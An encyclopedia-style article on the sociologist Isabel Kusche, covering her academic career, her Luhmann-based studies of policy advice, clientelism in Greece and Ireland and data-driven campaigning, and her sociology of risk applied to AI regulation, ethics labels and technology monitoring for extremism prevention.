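# Isabel Kusche: career, political sociology and work on AI regulation

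## Education, academic posts and the theory she works with

Isabel Kusche is a German sociologist and, since October 2021, professor of sociology with a focus on digital media at the University of Bamberg. Most of her writing is about politics, particularly how politicians use advice and deal with voters. She began writing about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019. In 2024 the *Journal of Risk Research* published her critical article on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI.

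Kusche had studied political decisions for some twenty years before she wrote about AI law, and one of her first posts was partly in the sociology of risk. This background probably explains why a sociologist of politics takes part in debates about AI regulation, since a law on AI is a political decision about harms that may or may not occur. The link is inferred from dates and titles, such as those in the University of Bamberg's *Publications Professorship of Sociology with Focus on Digital Media*, which does not state her motives.

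### Education and posts

Kusche studied sociology at the Technical University of Dresden and received her diploma in 2002. From 1999 to 2000, she spent a year in the sociology department of the New School in New York on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service, according to the University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Isabel Kusche*. After her diploma, she worked for a few months at the University of Jena on a project comparing employment systems and job security in eastern and western German companies.

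In 2002 she moved to Bielefeld University, where she was a research associate in political communication and the sociology of risk until 2008. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), whose theory of society she has used ever since, had worked there. Her earliest listed publication, written with K. P. Japp in 2004, applies his vocabulary to the political system and examines the difference between how politics produces decisions and how it presents them. She received her doctorate in 2008 for a thesis on policy advice. The sociology faculty's list of doctorates, *Promotionen an der Fakultät für Soziologie ab Sommersemester 2007*, places it in the winter semester of 2007/08.

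She then held posts at Osnabrück, Kiel and the MSH in Hamburg. At Osnabrück she also completed her habilitation, the second, larger qualification that German universities have traditionally expected of future professors. It qualified her to teach sociology and was dated 15 July 2015, according to the news section of the German Sociological Association's journal. Her thesis dealt with political clientelism, the use of public office to grant private advantages in the expectation of votes or other support, and with informal power on what its title calls the European periphery.

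On 1 October 2015 she began a three-year fellowship at the Aarhus Institute of Advanced Studies (AIAS) in Denmark, which the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme helped to fund. According to AIAS's *Non-programmatic Politics in Times of Fiscal Crisis*, her project compared how parties in Great Britain, Ireland, Spain and Greece kept voters when public money ran short. From October 2018 to July 2019 she was a fellow at the University of Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH). According to IASH's *Dr Isabel Kusche*, she worked on how analysing very large data sets might affect the relationship between politicians and voters. She then worked as a researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe until 2021, when Bamberg appointed her to her chair.

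Kusche took up her chair at Bamberg six years after her habilitation. In that time her projects moved from studying favours for voters to studying data about them, and her last employer before Bamberg was an institute for the study of technology, so her interest in AI seems to have developed gradually. The university still lists clientelism and political consulting among her research interests, along with political communication and the "social expectations and evaluations" that surround applications of AI.

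Since January 2023 Kusche has also been a co-editor of the *Zeitschrift für Soziologie*, which the University of Bamberg counts among the leading German-language sociology journals (*Prof. Dr. Isabel Kusche as Co-Editor of the "Zeitschrift für Soziologie"*). The volumes for 2023 to 2025 name her as one of six editors. The journal had already published her 2004 article with Japp and articles of her own in 2012 and 2022.

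### Luhmann's theory in a Greek shop

Luhmann gave the ordinary word "expectations", which appears in that Bamberg entry on AI, a technical meaning. Kusche uses his systems theory throughout her publications, whatever their subject. She has applied it to political consulting (2012), social movements (2016), the sharing of digital files (2017) and ideology (in German in 2021 and in English in 2026). Four of its ideas are enough to follow her work, and a scene near the start of *Politischer Klientelismus* (2016), her book on Greece and Ireland, can illustrate all four.

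Kadritzke described the scene in a newspaper report on the Greek election of May 2012. In earlier campaigns, he wrote, every candidate with decent prospects rented a shop for some weeks, hung it with party flags and filled it with brochures. Voters came in and negotiated what they would get for their vote, such as a contract for a small business, a job for a son at the state electricity company, or a recommendation for a daughter to a professor close to the party. Suppose a woman walks in to ask about the job for her son.

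For Luhmann, society consists of communication rather than people. In this scene, it includes the woman's request, the candidate's promise, the gossip in the street afterwards and Kadritzke's article. What the woman privately thinks of the candidate is not part of society until somebody puts it into words or gestures that others can respond to. A sociologist who follows Luhmann therefore does not have to guess at her real motives and can study what her request makes possible next, such as a promise, a refusal or a scandal. Kusche concludes that people repeatedly draw the line between politics and other things in communication, and sometimes fail to draw it.

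Luhmann thought that communication in modern society is divided into large systems, among them politics, the economy, law, science and education, each of which handles one kind of problem by its own criteria. Politics uses power to make decisions that bind everybody, and the economy uses payments to deal with scarce goods. This division is called functional differentiation. Under it, the electricity company would hire the best-qualified applicant, the contract would go to the firm with the best offer, and the professor would look only at the daughter's work. In the shop, all three are offered in exchange for votes. Kusche therefore treats clientelism as a test case for the theory. The woman and the candidate are trading, which Luhmann would assign to the economy, but in the same act the candidate is exercising power, which he would assign to politics.

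Nobody has written this arrangement down, but it holds because of what each side expects. The woman asks for a favour because she expects the candidate to expect such requests. The candidate has rented the shop because he expects voters to expect favours, though he may find the whole business tiresome. Luhmann called these expectations about expectations, and he thought the lasting structures of social life were made of them. They don't require much enthusiasm, only that each side keeps counting on the other. They can also change quickly. Kadritzke reported that in 2012 the candidates did without their shops. They had no more public jobs to hand out, and they feared that an office with party flags would attract furious citizens and end up with broken windows. The candidates had revised their idea of what voters expected from them.

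The last of the four ideas is second-order observation. For Luhmann, to observe is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it, for example by calling something a favour rather than a right. A second-order observer watches how someone else does this. Anyone could see who was doing business with whom in the Greek shops, so a rival candidate across the street could learn not only how many people visited but also whether voters saw politics as a contest between programmes or as a place to find work for their children. Politicians are usually in the same position. They cannot observe voters' thoughts directly, so they rely on signs of how voters see things, such as polls, newspaper comment and the behaviour of competitors.

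Journalists and scholars observe at second order too. When Kadritzke wrote of a client system, he was describing and judging how voters and candidates understood their dealings. Kusche studies such observers in the Irish half of her book. She examines parliamentary speeches and articles in the two main newspapers that use the word "clientelism", and works out what the speakers and writers took politics to be and what they thought others expected of it.

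### What the theory can claim, and what critics hold against it

Kusche finds that none of the usual definitions of corruption settles cases like the bargain in the shop. The campaign group Transparency International applies a standard so strict that even lobbying counts as corruption. Some political scientists argue, by contrast, that where organised interests regularly take part in government, one can hardly separate public from private interests, and the idea of political corruption becomes hard to apply. Kusche agrees with Philp's 1997 argument that anyone who calls something politically corrupt already has a view of what normal politics is.

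Philp concluded that the study of corruption needs normative political theory, meaning theory about how politics ought to be. Kusche takes up the same problem but doesn't adopt his solution. She asks how the people involved, and those who watch them, draw the line between politics and everything else, and what follows when they draw it differently or not at all. Her claims are about how a political system describes itself and makes decisions, not about whether the woman was wrong to ask or what law the Greek parliament should pass. Answering those questions requires values from outside the theory, and the same is true for any work that stays within it, whether on a Greek election or a European regulation.

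Critics of systems theory often complain that it separates systems so sharply that it overlooks what happens between them. A call for papers in the same news pages of the sociologists' journal, for a conference on social networks in Berlin in May 2016, is one example. The organisers wrote that most theories of society do without any link to empirical research, and that followers of Luhmann usually treat networks of personal ties as secondary to the large systems and parasitic on them.

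Kusche makes much the same criticism of theories of differentiation in her own field. Some of them leave out informal exchange between politicians and voters altogether. Others treat it as a remnant of an older kind of society, or as something found outside Europe and explained by the legacy of colonialism. These theories would either leave out the woman in the shop or treat her as proof that Greece is not quite modern.

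Kusche replies by returning to Luhmann's earlier work. His later work centres on the assumptions that a system produces its operations only from its own operations and that it sorts whatever it meets by a single either-or distinction, as law does with legal and illegal. She thinks these assumptions tend to block the study of clientelism because they fix in advance what can count as politics. She finds his older theory of power more useful because it includes informal power, which operates alongside or against the powers laid down in formal rules and which Luhmann expected to find in every democracy. Under this theory, the candidate's power over the woman, whose son he can help or leave waiting, is one variety of informal power that a sociologist can compare with others and need not explain away.

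Her choice of countries is part of the reply. Greece and Ireland are both European democracies, so anyone who dismissed them as insufficiently differentiated would have to say where functional differentiation exists at all. How far politics has separated from its surroundings in each country becomes a question for research.

This answers the charge of blindness, but it means admitting that the theory in its final form was inadequate. Other sociologists have gone further. The Berlin organisers mention Dirk Baecker, who gives networks the same rank as systems, and Stephan Fuchs, who treats systems as a special case of networks. Kusche is more cautious. She keeps functional differentiation as her starting point and compares two countries where, by her own account, the pattern is recognisable in principle. Her comparison can therefore show that politics is more distinct in one country than in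 the other, but it could hardly have shown that it was a mistake to assume the pattern.

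## Policy advice, clientelism and voter data

Politicians in every democracy keep their posts only if enough people vote for them, but those votes are cast later and in secret. The Greek candidates who gave up their shops in 2012 believed that voters had lost patience with them, but they could only guess how a particular street or family would vote. To deal with this uncertainty, politicians can pay for advice, do favours or collect data about voters, and Kusche has studied all three, roughly in that order.

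### Advice and campaign consulting

Kusche published *Politikberatung und die Herstellung von Entscheidungssicherheit im politischen System* (roughly "Policy advice and the production of certainty for decisions in the political system") in 2008, the year of her doctorate. The word "production" suggests that she meant the certainty politicians can gain from taking advice, whether or not the advice is right.

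In *Funktionale Politikberatung* (2011), the political scientist Edwin Czerwick complained that most writing on policy advice was descriptive and often repetitive. He wrote that theoretical breakthroughs were rare and named a 2007 publication by Kusche as the exception. He also cited her for the point that causal reasoning is built into advice, because an adviser has to tell the client that one thing will lead to another. Czerwick doubted that causal laws could explain much in this field, since people act on impulse and some prophecies fulfil or defeat themselves.

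Kusche returned to causal claims in her work on the consultants who help politicians win elections. A consultant might credit a candidate's rise in the polls to an advertisement about hospital waiting times, which gives the candidate an expert reason to run more of them. But the consultant has picked one cause out of many, and the other side's consultant may credit the same rise to a clumsy interview and advise accordingly. Both camps then order new polls to see how voters reacted to the latest moves, and each watches how the other interprets the results.

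Kusche (2012), in *Understanding Political Consulting*, concluded that consulting reduces uncertainty about single campaign decisions but increases it in politics as a whole. Because consultants' causal claims are selective, they lead politicians to watch public opinion, and one another's reading of it, more closely. This is a theoretical argument based on existing research, most of it American. She thought it held only where politics had become a distinct system that reacts largely to itself. In Russia, where she saw functional differentiation as barely begun, the equivalent of consulting had a different character.

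### Clientelism, corruption and brokerage

A favour seems more reliable to a politician than a forecast, because it gives a particular person a reason to vote a particular way. Kusche calls this clientelism whether the politician merely expects support in return or makes the favour conditional on it.

Clientelism overlaps with corruption but does not fit its usual types. The political scientist James Scott distinguished parochial corruption, in which officials favour relatives and friends, from market corruption, in which they favour whoever pays most. A client need not be a relative or friend, and gives political support rather than money. Some scholars add that the politician provides administrative decisions rather than cash, though Kusche objects that many such decisions lead to money in the end. Others point out that a bribe can buy a single decision, while patron and client may deal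 with each other for years without settling in advance what either owes. In anti-corruption clientelism, activists who want to expose a corrupt official get help from politicians who hope to embarrass a rival.

Scholars in the 1960s mostly expected clientelism to disappear as countries modernised. Later researchers also found it in socialist states and established democracies, and some argued that it can grow when everyone gets the vote. Journalists have used the word more loosely. During the European debt crisis, some applied it to a German party leader's proposal to raise the tax allowance for commuters, but nobody concluded that Germany would soon be in Greece's position.

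Brokerage is harder to tell apart from clientelism. A broker helps citizens deal with public offices but does not make the help depend on their votes. In *Irish clientelism*, Komito (1984) reported on anthropological research he carried out in Dublin from 1978 to 1981. He found that people could seek a broker's help without becoming clients, although clientelism mattered within party politics. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that Irish voters who got state benefits through a politician became that politician's clients.

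### The double circuit of power

Kusche adapted Luhmann's model of the political system to work out where such practices fit in a democracy. Luhmann divided this system into party politics, public administration and the public, and described how power circulates among them.

Constitutions describe a formal circuit of power in which voters choose politicians, politicians pass laws and budgets that bind officials, and officials make decisions that bind voters. Luhmann thought that power also flows in the opposite direction, through an informal circuit that can work without anyone breaking the law. Politicians lack the time and knowledge to write most laws themselves, so they depend on drafts from officials. A minister who formally commands a department may in practice sign whatever it has drafted. Voters can't invent parties and programmes on election day, so they choose among the ones that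 politicians offer. Officials often need the cooperation of the people they regulate and have to make concessions to them.

In *Political Clientelism and Democracy*, Kusche (2014) asked what happens to the model when voters expect favours instead of policies, and she developed her answer further in her 2016 book. The formal circuit stays in place, and the informal one looks much like Luhmann's. Politicians still have informal power over voters, but they get it from the benefits they promise and deliver. She found that the relationship between politicians and the administration changes most. In the Greek example, a candidate can promise a woman's son a job at the electricity company only if he has some say in whom the company hires. A general law on public employment does not give him that, so he has to influence individual decisions that the formal circuit leaves to officials.

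In *Political Clientelism and Democracy* she listed five respects in which the two kinds of system differ:

- the complexity of policies
- how general political support is
- the grounds on which individual politicians become important
- the way people put forward their interests
- the outside influences that matter most

The second probably matters most to a politician who is unsure of winning the next election. People who like a party's programme may support it through many decisions that don't concern them, but the mother whose son is turned down has less reason to be patient. Kusche used Mexico's democratisation to show how clientelistic power affects the relation between legally codified and informal power.

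### Greece and Ireland

Kusche first asked whether Luhmann's version of the informal circuit or the clientelistic version describes Greece better. The language barrier limited her to studies in German and English. From these she concluded that the clientelistic version fitted better until at least the mid-1990s, and that clientelism probably remained important afterwards. She also found a weakness in the model, which has no place for the European Union. EU influence seemed to stabilise Greek clientelism in some ways, but the conditions for joining the euro worked like a programme of reform that competition between the Greek parties would hardly have produced. She drew only cautious conclusions about how the financial crisis affected clientelism.

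Ireland was the more doubtful case of clientelism. Its deputies spend much of their time on individual constituents' problems. Irish politicians and journalists have often called this clientelism, but most Irish political scientists would now call it brokerage.

A woman in a four-seat constituency might apply for a medical card, which gives its holder free treatment by a doctor, and hear nothing. She goes to see two deputies from Fianna Fáil, long the largest party, and then one each from Fine Gael and Labour. All four write to the office in charge, and the card arrives some weeks later.

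None of the four could have made the help conditional on her vote, because she could have gone to the other three and none of them will see her ballot paper. Kusche therefore found that such cases do not involve conditional favours. Sending the woman away would still be unwise. Irish voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and a vote can pass to the next choice when a candidate is eliminated or has more votes than needed. A second or third preference may therefore decide a seat, and the two Fianna Fáil deputies are competing with each other as well as with the other parties.

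The formal circuit worked as usual, with politicians making the rules for medical cards and officials applying them. The deputies sent their four letters outside this circuit. The letters may have made no difference, since the woman may have been entitled to the card from the start, but neither she nor the deputies can tell. If she thinks a letter helped, she will ask for another next time and advise her neighbours to do the same, and the deputies will keep writing because they expect her to ask. They help everyone who comes because they don't know how anyone will vote.

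In 1990 Micheál Martin, a Fianna Fáil deputy who later became prime minister, complained in parliament about this kind of duplicated work. He said that people brought deputies their problems with medical cards, free travel, housing and welfare, and that a deputy who did not deal with them would lose the next election. He blamed the electoral system. A year later another deputy, Eric Byrne, blamed the centralised state and said that politicians should not have to act "like a wet nurse" for their constituents.

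In *The Accusation of Clientelism*, Kusche (2017) studied such speeches along with articles in the *Irish Times* and the *Irish Independent*. She searched for "clientelism" and older expressions such as "parish pump politics", concentrating on 1981 to 2012. She coded each speech or article as critical, neutral or positive and recorded whom or what it criticised, such as a party, local government or the whole political system. She chose the most elaborate passages for closer interpretation.

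The term "clientelism" spread from academic research to the Irish parliament and newspapers in the early 1980s. Small left-wing parties adopted it early and used it often. Senators elected by university graduates hold a tenth of the seats in the upper house but accounted for about a third of the references to clientelism there. Criticism of clientelism peaked around 1988 to 1990, in 1993 and again from 2010 to 2012, after the banking collapse. Kusche found only ten explicitly positive statements about clientelism in parliament over thirty years, eight of them from Fianna Fáil. Brian Lenihan, a Fianna Fáil minister, called the charge of clientelism "a code for saying that we stay close to our voters".

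In this article, Kusche draws on the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who hold that people justify and criticise conduct by appealing to a limited number of incompatible standards. The civic standard requires a deputy to speak for everyone and set aside particular interests. Under the domestic standard, which values personal ties, a good deputy looks after the people he or she knows. Accusing a deputy of clientelism means applying the civic standard to a relationship that also has domestic features. This explains how the accusation could flourish after political scientists had decided the term was wrong.

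The deputy who first used the word "clientelism" in the lower house, in 1983, hoped that an ombudsman would reduce it, and Ireland appointed its first ombudsman soon afterwards. Later laws set up offices across the country to inform citizens about public services. Kusche does not treat criticism of clientelism as the direct cause of these reforms. They gave citizens easier access to the administration, but deputies continued their constituency work much as before. In her 2016 book, Kusche attributed its persistence to a general expectation that informal power is superior to formal power. A new information office does little to change that expectation if people believe that a deputy's letter works better.

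The Irish material shows how politicians and journalists described the practice, but not how many voters asked for help or what they received. A search for particular words also misses descriptions that used other terms, and the *Irish Times* used the words far more often than its rival. Kusche had no comparable material for Greece, so her comparison can't establish whether Greeks and Irish people saw their dealings with politicians differently. It does support the narrower conclusion that similar-looking requests for help can rest on different relations between politicians and officials.

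Kusche's Aarhus project started from the assumption that a fiscal crisis may encourage clientelism. A government in such a crisis can't offer voters an attractive programme, she reasoned, so it may rely more on other ways of keeping their support. AIAS describes these as ways of distributing resources without public criteria, or in breach of them for a party's benefit. Researchers had seen a link between fiscal crises and clientelism in Latin America but had largely neglected it in Europe. The journalist who described the Greek shops, by contrast, thought that the crisis there had almost ended clientelism.

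### From favours to data

A politician who wants to do favours has to know who needs what. Parties can now learn some of this by collecting data, which was the subject of Kusche's year in Edinburgh. According to IASH, she planned to study the formal and informal institutions that determine how much data European campaigns can get, and whether campaigns actually use it to address small groups differently.

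In *The old in the new*, Kusche (2020) identified four similarities between clientelism and datafied campaigning, in which parties use large amounts of data about voters to decide whom to address and how. She contrasted both with the Western European party politics of the later twentieth century, with its ideologies, issues and mass-media appeals.

Clientelism and the use of voter data in campaigns both make the relation between politician and voter more personal through intermediaries. A village broker may know a family's troubles, while a data firm or canvasser may supply a profile of a household. In both, the party repeatedly monitors voters, who learn little about what it knows. Both also favour particular people or groups over the public at large, which Kusche links to populist appeals. It is unclear in both how freely the voter acts. Scholars of clientelism disagree about whether clients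 can do without a patron or can only choose which one to have, and there is similar doubt about how freely a voter responds to an advertisement fitted to her profile.

Most research on data and surveillance draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Kusche thought this research missed problems specific to elections, and that a comparison with clientelism, whose harms are known, could make vague worries about data more concrete. Her comparison is incomplete, however, because a successful client gets a job or a contract, while a targeted voter may get only an advertisement.

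Other researchers doubt that data campaigns are as powerful as their reputation suggests. Baldwin-Philippi (2019), in *Data campaigning*, contrasted the confidence of journalists and campaign staff with the mixed findings of scholars. *The Shock of the Old?* quotes the political scientist Philip Cowley's rule that the campaign techniques that attract the most attention matter least. Luke, Bon and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Campaigning in a Comparative Context*, reviewed studies of recent elections and found great variation. In Sweden, the three parties that used data most were also the richest. Many Australian campaigners lacked the money for sophisticated methods or distrusted the data. In the 2021 German election, parties targeted their Google advertisements only somewhat by age and not by gender.

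These findings weaken the claim that data wins elections, but Kusche's comparison does not depend on that claim. They are relevant to her points about monitoring and particular groups, because a party that barely sorts its voters has little in common with a patron who knows each client. How closely the use of voter data resembles clientelism therefore varies by country and party.

Kusche's later work on the secret ballot implies that even an exaggerated belief in data can affect politics. In *Private voting, public opinion and political uncertainty* (2022), she argued that secret voting and public opinion used to complement each other, because politicians dealt with the uncertainty created by private votes by observing public opinion. She wrote that the privacy of the vote becomes a problem once people believe that recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising have an overriding influence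 on how people vote. She has since written about deepfakes, in *Politische Öffentlichkeit, Desinformation und das Problem von Deepfakes* (2024), and about closed digital groups (2026), whose conversations politicians and journalists cannot easily observe.

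## From the sociology of risk to artificial intelligence

While writing her thesis on policy advice at Bielefeld, Kusche also worked on risk. In 2008 she and Klaus Peter Japp contributed a chapter called "Systems theory and risk" to *Social Theories of Risk and Uncertainty*, which also covers rival approaches. According to the University of Bamberg's list of her publications, the word "risk" did not appear in her titles again until 2023, when she published a chapter on AI.

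### Risk and danger

Luhmann contrasted risk with danger, whereas everyday speech contrasts it with safety. Both risk and danger refer to possible future harm. The harm is a risk for someone who attributes it to their own decision, and a danger for someone who attributes it to anything else, such as the weather or another person's decision. Safety is only a value that people strive for, since every decision leaves some possibility of harm.

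The same accident can therefore be a risk to one person and a danger to another. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses this distinction to analyse the dispute over who was responsible for the disaster. Japp and Kusche's chapter deals with three dimensions of communication about risk, which Luhmann found in all communication. If a company is considering running an old nuclear power station for another ten years and a family lives three kilometres away, the company and the family can disagree in each of these dimensions.

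In the time dimension, the company has to decide now about a harm that may occur later. If the reactor fails in the eighth year, people will judge the decision by what they know then. Closing the station is also a risk, because electricity may run short. The family has no such decision to make and can only wait.

The factual dimension concerns what anyone can know about the harm. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for useful statistics, so engineers rely on expert judgement to estimate how likely one is. The company may consider that estimate good enough, while the family may read that other experts disagree and conclude that nobody knows.

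In the social dimension, the company makes a decision that affects the family. Japp and Kusche expected conflict where people think a danger is considerable and can trace it to a risk that others have taken. Those people can protest even if they had no part in the decision. A better estimate of the probability of harm may not end the protest, because the family also objects to having had no say.

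In *Risiko*, Japp argued that risk cuts across society's systems rather than belonging to any one of them. A power station, for example, is an investment for its owners, a technical problem for its engineers and possibly an election issue for the government that licenses it. Risk is therefore a natural subject for a sociologist of politics, who can ask what politicians do when voters blame them for a danger.

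### Checking the decisions of machines

Kusche's first publication on AI came out of her time in Edinburgh. In *Menschliche und maschinelle Entscheidungsrationalität* ("Human and machine decision rationality"), Klimczak, Kusche and colleagues (2019) asked how people could keep control of decisions made by artificial neural networks, and what would lead society to accept such decisions. A neural network passes data through a very large number of connections, whose weights are set by training.

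If a bank's network refuses someone a loan, a technician can recalculate every step and still be unable to tell the applicant why. A bank clerk could give a reason, but according to the article, it may have little to do with how she reached her decision. People tend to explain their conduct in terms that others accept in the situation. They also have limited information and judge by intuition and emotion. A network avoids these weaknesses but has a kind of prejudice of its own. A program that reads German handwriting treats E as far more likely than X because E is more common. This is reasonable, but it means the program will sometimes misread an X. When programs sort people instead of letters, they can reinforce the prejudices of the society that supplied the data.

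The four authors proposed using one AI system to check another and explain that system's decisions in a form people could follow and question. Existing methods for explaining AI had had only limited success and mostly dealt with single decisions.

The authors also thought that a technical solution would need organisations to support it, and gave the example of steam boilers. Boilers exploded so often in the nineteenth century that officials in the German states set strict construction rules, which held up technical improvement. The owners then formed voluntary inspection associations, which were very successful at preventing accidents and later gave rise to the TÜV organisations that still inspect German cars and machinery. Klimczak and colleagues expected similar testing and certification to make AI, and the organisations using it, more acceptable to the public.

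They recognised that acceptance would also depend on whose interests AI served. They added that critics who warn of AI's power to steer each person's behaviour may strengthen the belief that its decisions are superior.

The comparison with boilers has a weakness. A boiler's owner, its inspector and the neighbours all agree that it should not explode, but people may disagree about what makes a loan decision fair. An inspector can test for fairness only after someone has defined it. Kusche took up this problem in her 2023 chapter.

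### Extremists, engineers and unexpected uses

At ITAS she applied the distinction between risk and danger to new technology in general. MOTRA, a German research network on radicalisation, began work in December 2019, and ITAS was responsible for monitoring technologies that might matter to extremists or the police. Kusche was the first-named author of the monitoring project's chapter in MOTRA's first annual report (2021) and co-edited the report.

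In *Technologiemonitoring zur Prävention von Extremismus und terroristischer Gewalt*, an early paper from the project, Kusche and Büscher asked how technology assessment could help prevent terrorism. Crime prevention often looks for behaviour that departs from the normal, but every innovation departs from the normal in some way. They proposed asking instead whether a technology solves a problem extremists have in coordinating their activities, such as communicating anonymously with people whose identity they can still verify.

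They tried this out on the Tor browser, which hides a user's IP address and gives access to hidden websites. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed Tor with a non-profit project, and the public could use it from 2003. The navy reasoned that military messages would be harder to find among many civilian ones. Drug dealers also used the hidden sites, and in 2015 the Islamic State set up a propaganda archive on one. Nobody had foreseen that Bitcoin, invented some years after Tor, would make criminal trade there much more practical.

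Most Tor users visit ordinary websites, and hidden services account for only an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of its traffic. Yet in a 2016 survey of more than 17,000 internet users in 17 countries, 73 per cent wanted to abolish the darknet, the part of the internet made up of these hidden services. Kusche and Büscher suggested that this suspicion had a downside, because companies that depend on tracking their users might have developed quite differently if anonymous browsing had spread widely. Security agencies therefore take risks too. They invite blame if they do nothing, but their preference for security can become a danger to others.

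The sequel, *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism and terrorist violence* (Büscher and Kusche, 2025), distinguished three intentions that observers attribute to people who deal with technology. Inventors want to offer something new and take risks to do so, those who assess technology want to avoid unwanted consequences, and malevolent users want to cause them. The usual term "dual use" suggests that a developer can recognise the harmful use in advance. Büscher and Kusche preferred "affordances", the possible uses that a particular person perceives in a technology, because a terrorist may see possibilities that its developer never imagined.

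The project questioned experts in two rounds in 2021. It identified 64 suitable people, of whom 25 took part and 17 completed both rounds. The experts rated four applications of machine learning, namely translation software, social bots, deepfakes and digital avatars, as both useful to extremists and soon within their reach. One expert thought deepfakes would make propaganda more effective, while another replied that its audience already knew extremists edited their videos and didn't mind. A third expected extremists to use AI to search court records for legal loopholes.

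In May 2022, thirteen experts met to imagine extremism in the "metaverse", the virtual world that Facebook's founder had announced the year before. They produced four scenarios from the point of view of ordinary users and four from that of extremists. In one scenario, the strong encryption and data protection that protect ordinary users also created ideal conditions for extremists.

As Büscher and Kusche acknowledge, these results show what a small group of experts could imagine. Most of those questioned in 2021 were men at universities or think tanks in English-speaking countries. The project had no access to extremists, and it left out ordinary citizens because scenarios of violence might distress them. A government therefore cannot use the findings to judge how likely any particular misuse is. In 2026 Büscher, Kusche and colleagues turned to AI specifically, both as an aid to extremist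 communication and as a tool for preventing extremism, in *Die Beiträge von KI zu extremistischer Kommunikation und Chancen KI-basierter Prävention*.

Kusche co-wrote *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn et al., 2025) with a five-person team that included sociologists and computer scientists from Karlsruhe and Bamberg. The paper examines the weaknesses that arise inside a technical system when AI takes over decisions from human operators, and that could cause accidents even when nobody intends harm. Its example is the microgrid, a local electricity network that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own.

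They started from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are to be expected where the parts of a system interact in complex ways and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. An AI controller changes both conditions. It can adapt to a sudden change in demand, which may give the system more slack, but it also makes the interactions between the parts more complex. From this and two other theories of safety they derived five things for designers to examine:

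- whether the system as a whole behaves in a linear or a complex way
- how much slack there is between its parts
- whether control is central or spread out
- how quickly the system changes
- how well its controllers can adapt

Gazos and colleagues conclude that principles for trustworthy AI are incomplete if they are applied only to a model in isolation. A controller could pass every test on its own and still cause trouble when it works alongside an older battery or switch. They were considering AI trained for narrow tasks, which they contrasted with human operators who can improvise. That contrast may be weaker for more general models, but the advice to examine the whole system doesn't depend on it.

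### AI as a tool and as a risk

Kusche (2023) brought these interests together in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*. She reported a Google Scholar search from mid-August 2020, so she was working on the chapter while at ITAS, about three years before it appeared. The chapter discusses the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, but not the bill that followed in 2021.

The search for "risk prediction" together with "machine learning" returned about 19,800 results. Kusche looked through the first 150 and found researchers using AI to predict diseases, traffic accidents, floods, bankruptcies, crimes and suicide attempts. Most of these uses seemed harmless and very useful to her. They continue a long tradition of using statistics to make an uncertain future more manageable.

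Insurance is the classic case. An insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but it can estimate how many will, and it spreads the cost among all of them. Some researchers expect AI to predict individual accidents. If it could, insurance would lose its purpose, because careful drivers would have nothing to insure against and the others couldn't afford the premium. Kusche cites a 2020 study by Barry and Charpentier, who found that car insurers had kept their existing classes of driver and added data on driving behaviour to them.

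People may also decide against using AI because they fear its consequences, and then AI itself becomes the risk. The White Paper listed material harms, such as injury, and immaterial ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Debates about nuclear power and chemical plants had mostly concerned accidents, but an AI system can cause immaterial harm while working as its makers intended.

Companies, governments and professional bodies responded with many ethical guidelines. Reviewers of these documents found that most listed the same principles, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but with different interpretations and little detail on who would enforce them. They also found that principles for which engineers had a technical remedy appeared more often than those without one, such as sustainability.

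Kusche examined one of the more ambitious attempts to put such principles into practice, an ethics label for AI systems proposed in 2020 by the AI Ethics Impact Group. The Bertelsmann Foundation and a German association of electrical engineers led the group. Experts would translate each value into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into things people can observe. A risk matrix would classify each use by how much harm it could do and how much the people affected depended on it. Riskier uses would require better ratings.

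Suppose an employment office wants a program to choose who gets a place on a training course, and the program's label must include a rating for fairness. Somebody must decide whether fairness means choosing the same share of men and women, making equally few mistakes about each, or giving priority to those who have been out of work longest. A program may do well by one standard and badly by another. Once the experts have chosen a standard and measured the program against it, the office sees only the rating. An unemployed woman who would have preferred a different standard cannot tell from the label that anyone made a choice.

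The risk matrix has the same difficulty. To judge how serious a wrong refusal would be, someone has to weigh the woman's lost opportunity against the money the office saves. The group admitted that values conflicted here and that nobody could logically deduce the criteria from the values. It wanted people to deliberate about them, but in what it called "a scientific and technically informed context". Kusche concluded that this turned a political question into a search for the right experts. She also objected that a label attaches values to a technical object, although people rank values differently across places and times.

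She saw some progress. Around 2000, regulators of genetically modified crops had treated risk as a matter for scientists and ethical worries as the emotional reaction of laypeople. AI guidelines treated ethics as a serious matter from the start, but she objected that they had made it another field of expertise.

### Specified and unspecified non-knowledge

The label's appeal to politicians relates to a distinction between two kinds of ignorance, which Kusche took from Japp and the American sociologist Robert Merton. One kind, specified non-knowledge, is a gap that someone can define precisely enough to expect research to close it. A police force may not know which neighbourhoods will have the most break-ins next month, but it can give an analyst records of past break-ins and ask for a forecast. The forecast gives the police a defensible reason to patrol one street rather than another, even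 though it won't prevent every break-in. Campaign consultants similarly give politicians an expert reason for their next advertisement.

Unspecified non-knowledge is whatever nobody has yet formulated as a question that research could investigate. An analyst forecasting crime has to choose some data and leave out the rest. The records may reflect where people report crimes rather than where crimes occur, or heavier patrols may change how residents treat each other. Research can look into these possibilities once someone has thought of them, but there will be others that nobody has thought of. Kusche argued that the problem of risky AI comes largely from what such choices leave out, so there are no data from which to calculate it.

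She thought the word "risk" hides this difference. Because people calculate some risks successfully, they assume experts have similar knowledge even where the experts have only their judgement. She wrote that if everyone used "risk" to mean only that a decision might turn out badly, it would become obvious that decisions about AI are political.

From this she concluded that AI depoliticises decisions in two steps. When an office automates decisions on welfare benefits, the question of who deserves help becomes a question of whether to use a particular system. When experts then assess the system's risks, the question of whether to use it also looks technical. Each step makes the other easier. Ethical principles, which people might once have used to reject a technology outright, become another matter for experts to negotiate.

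The argument is persuasive about labels and ratings, where a reader can check which choices have disappeared. Its conclusion that the public will stay quiet is less certain. Kusche herself noted that governments that promote AI make themselves clear targets for blame if many voters dislike the results.

### Conflict over AI since the chapter

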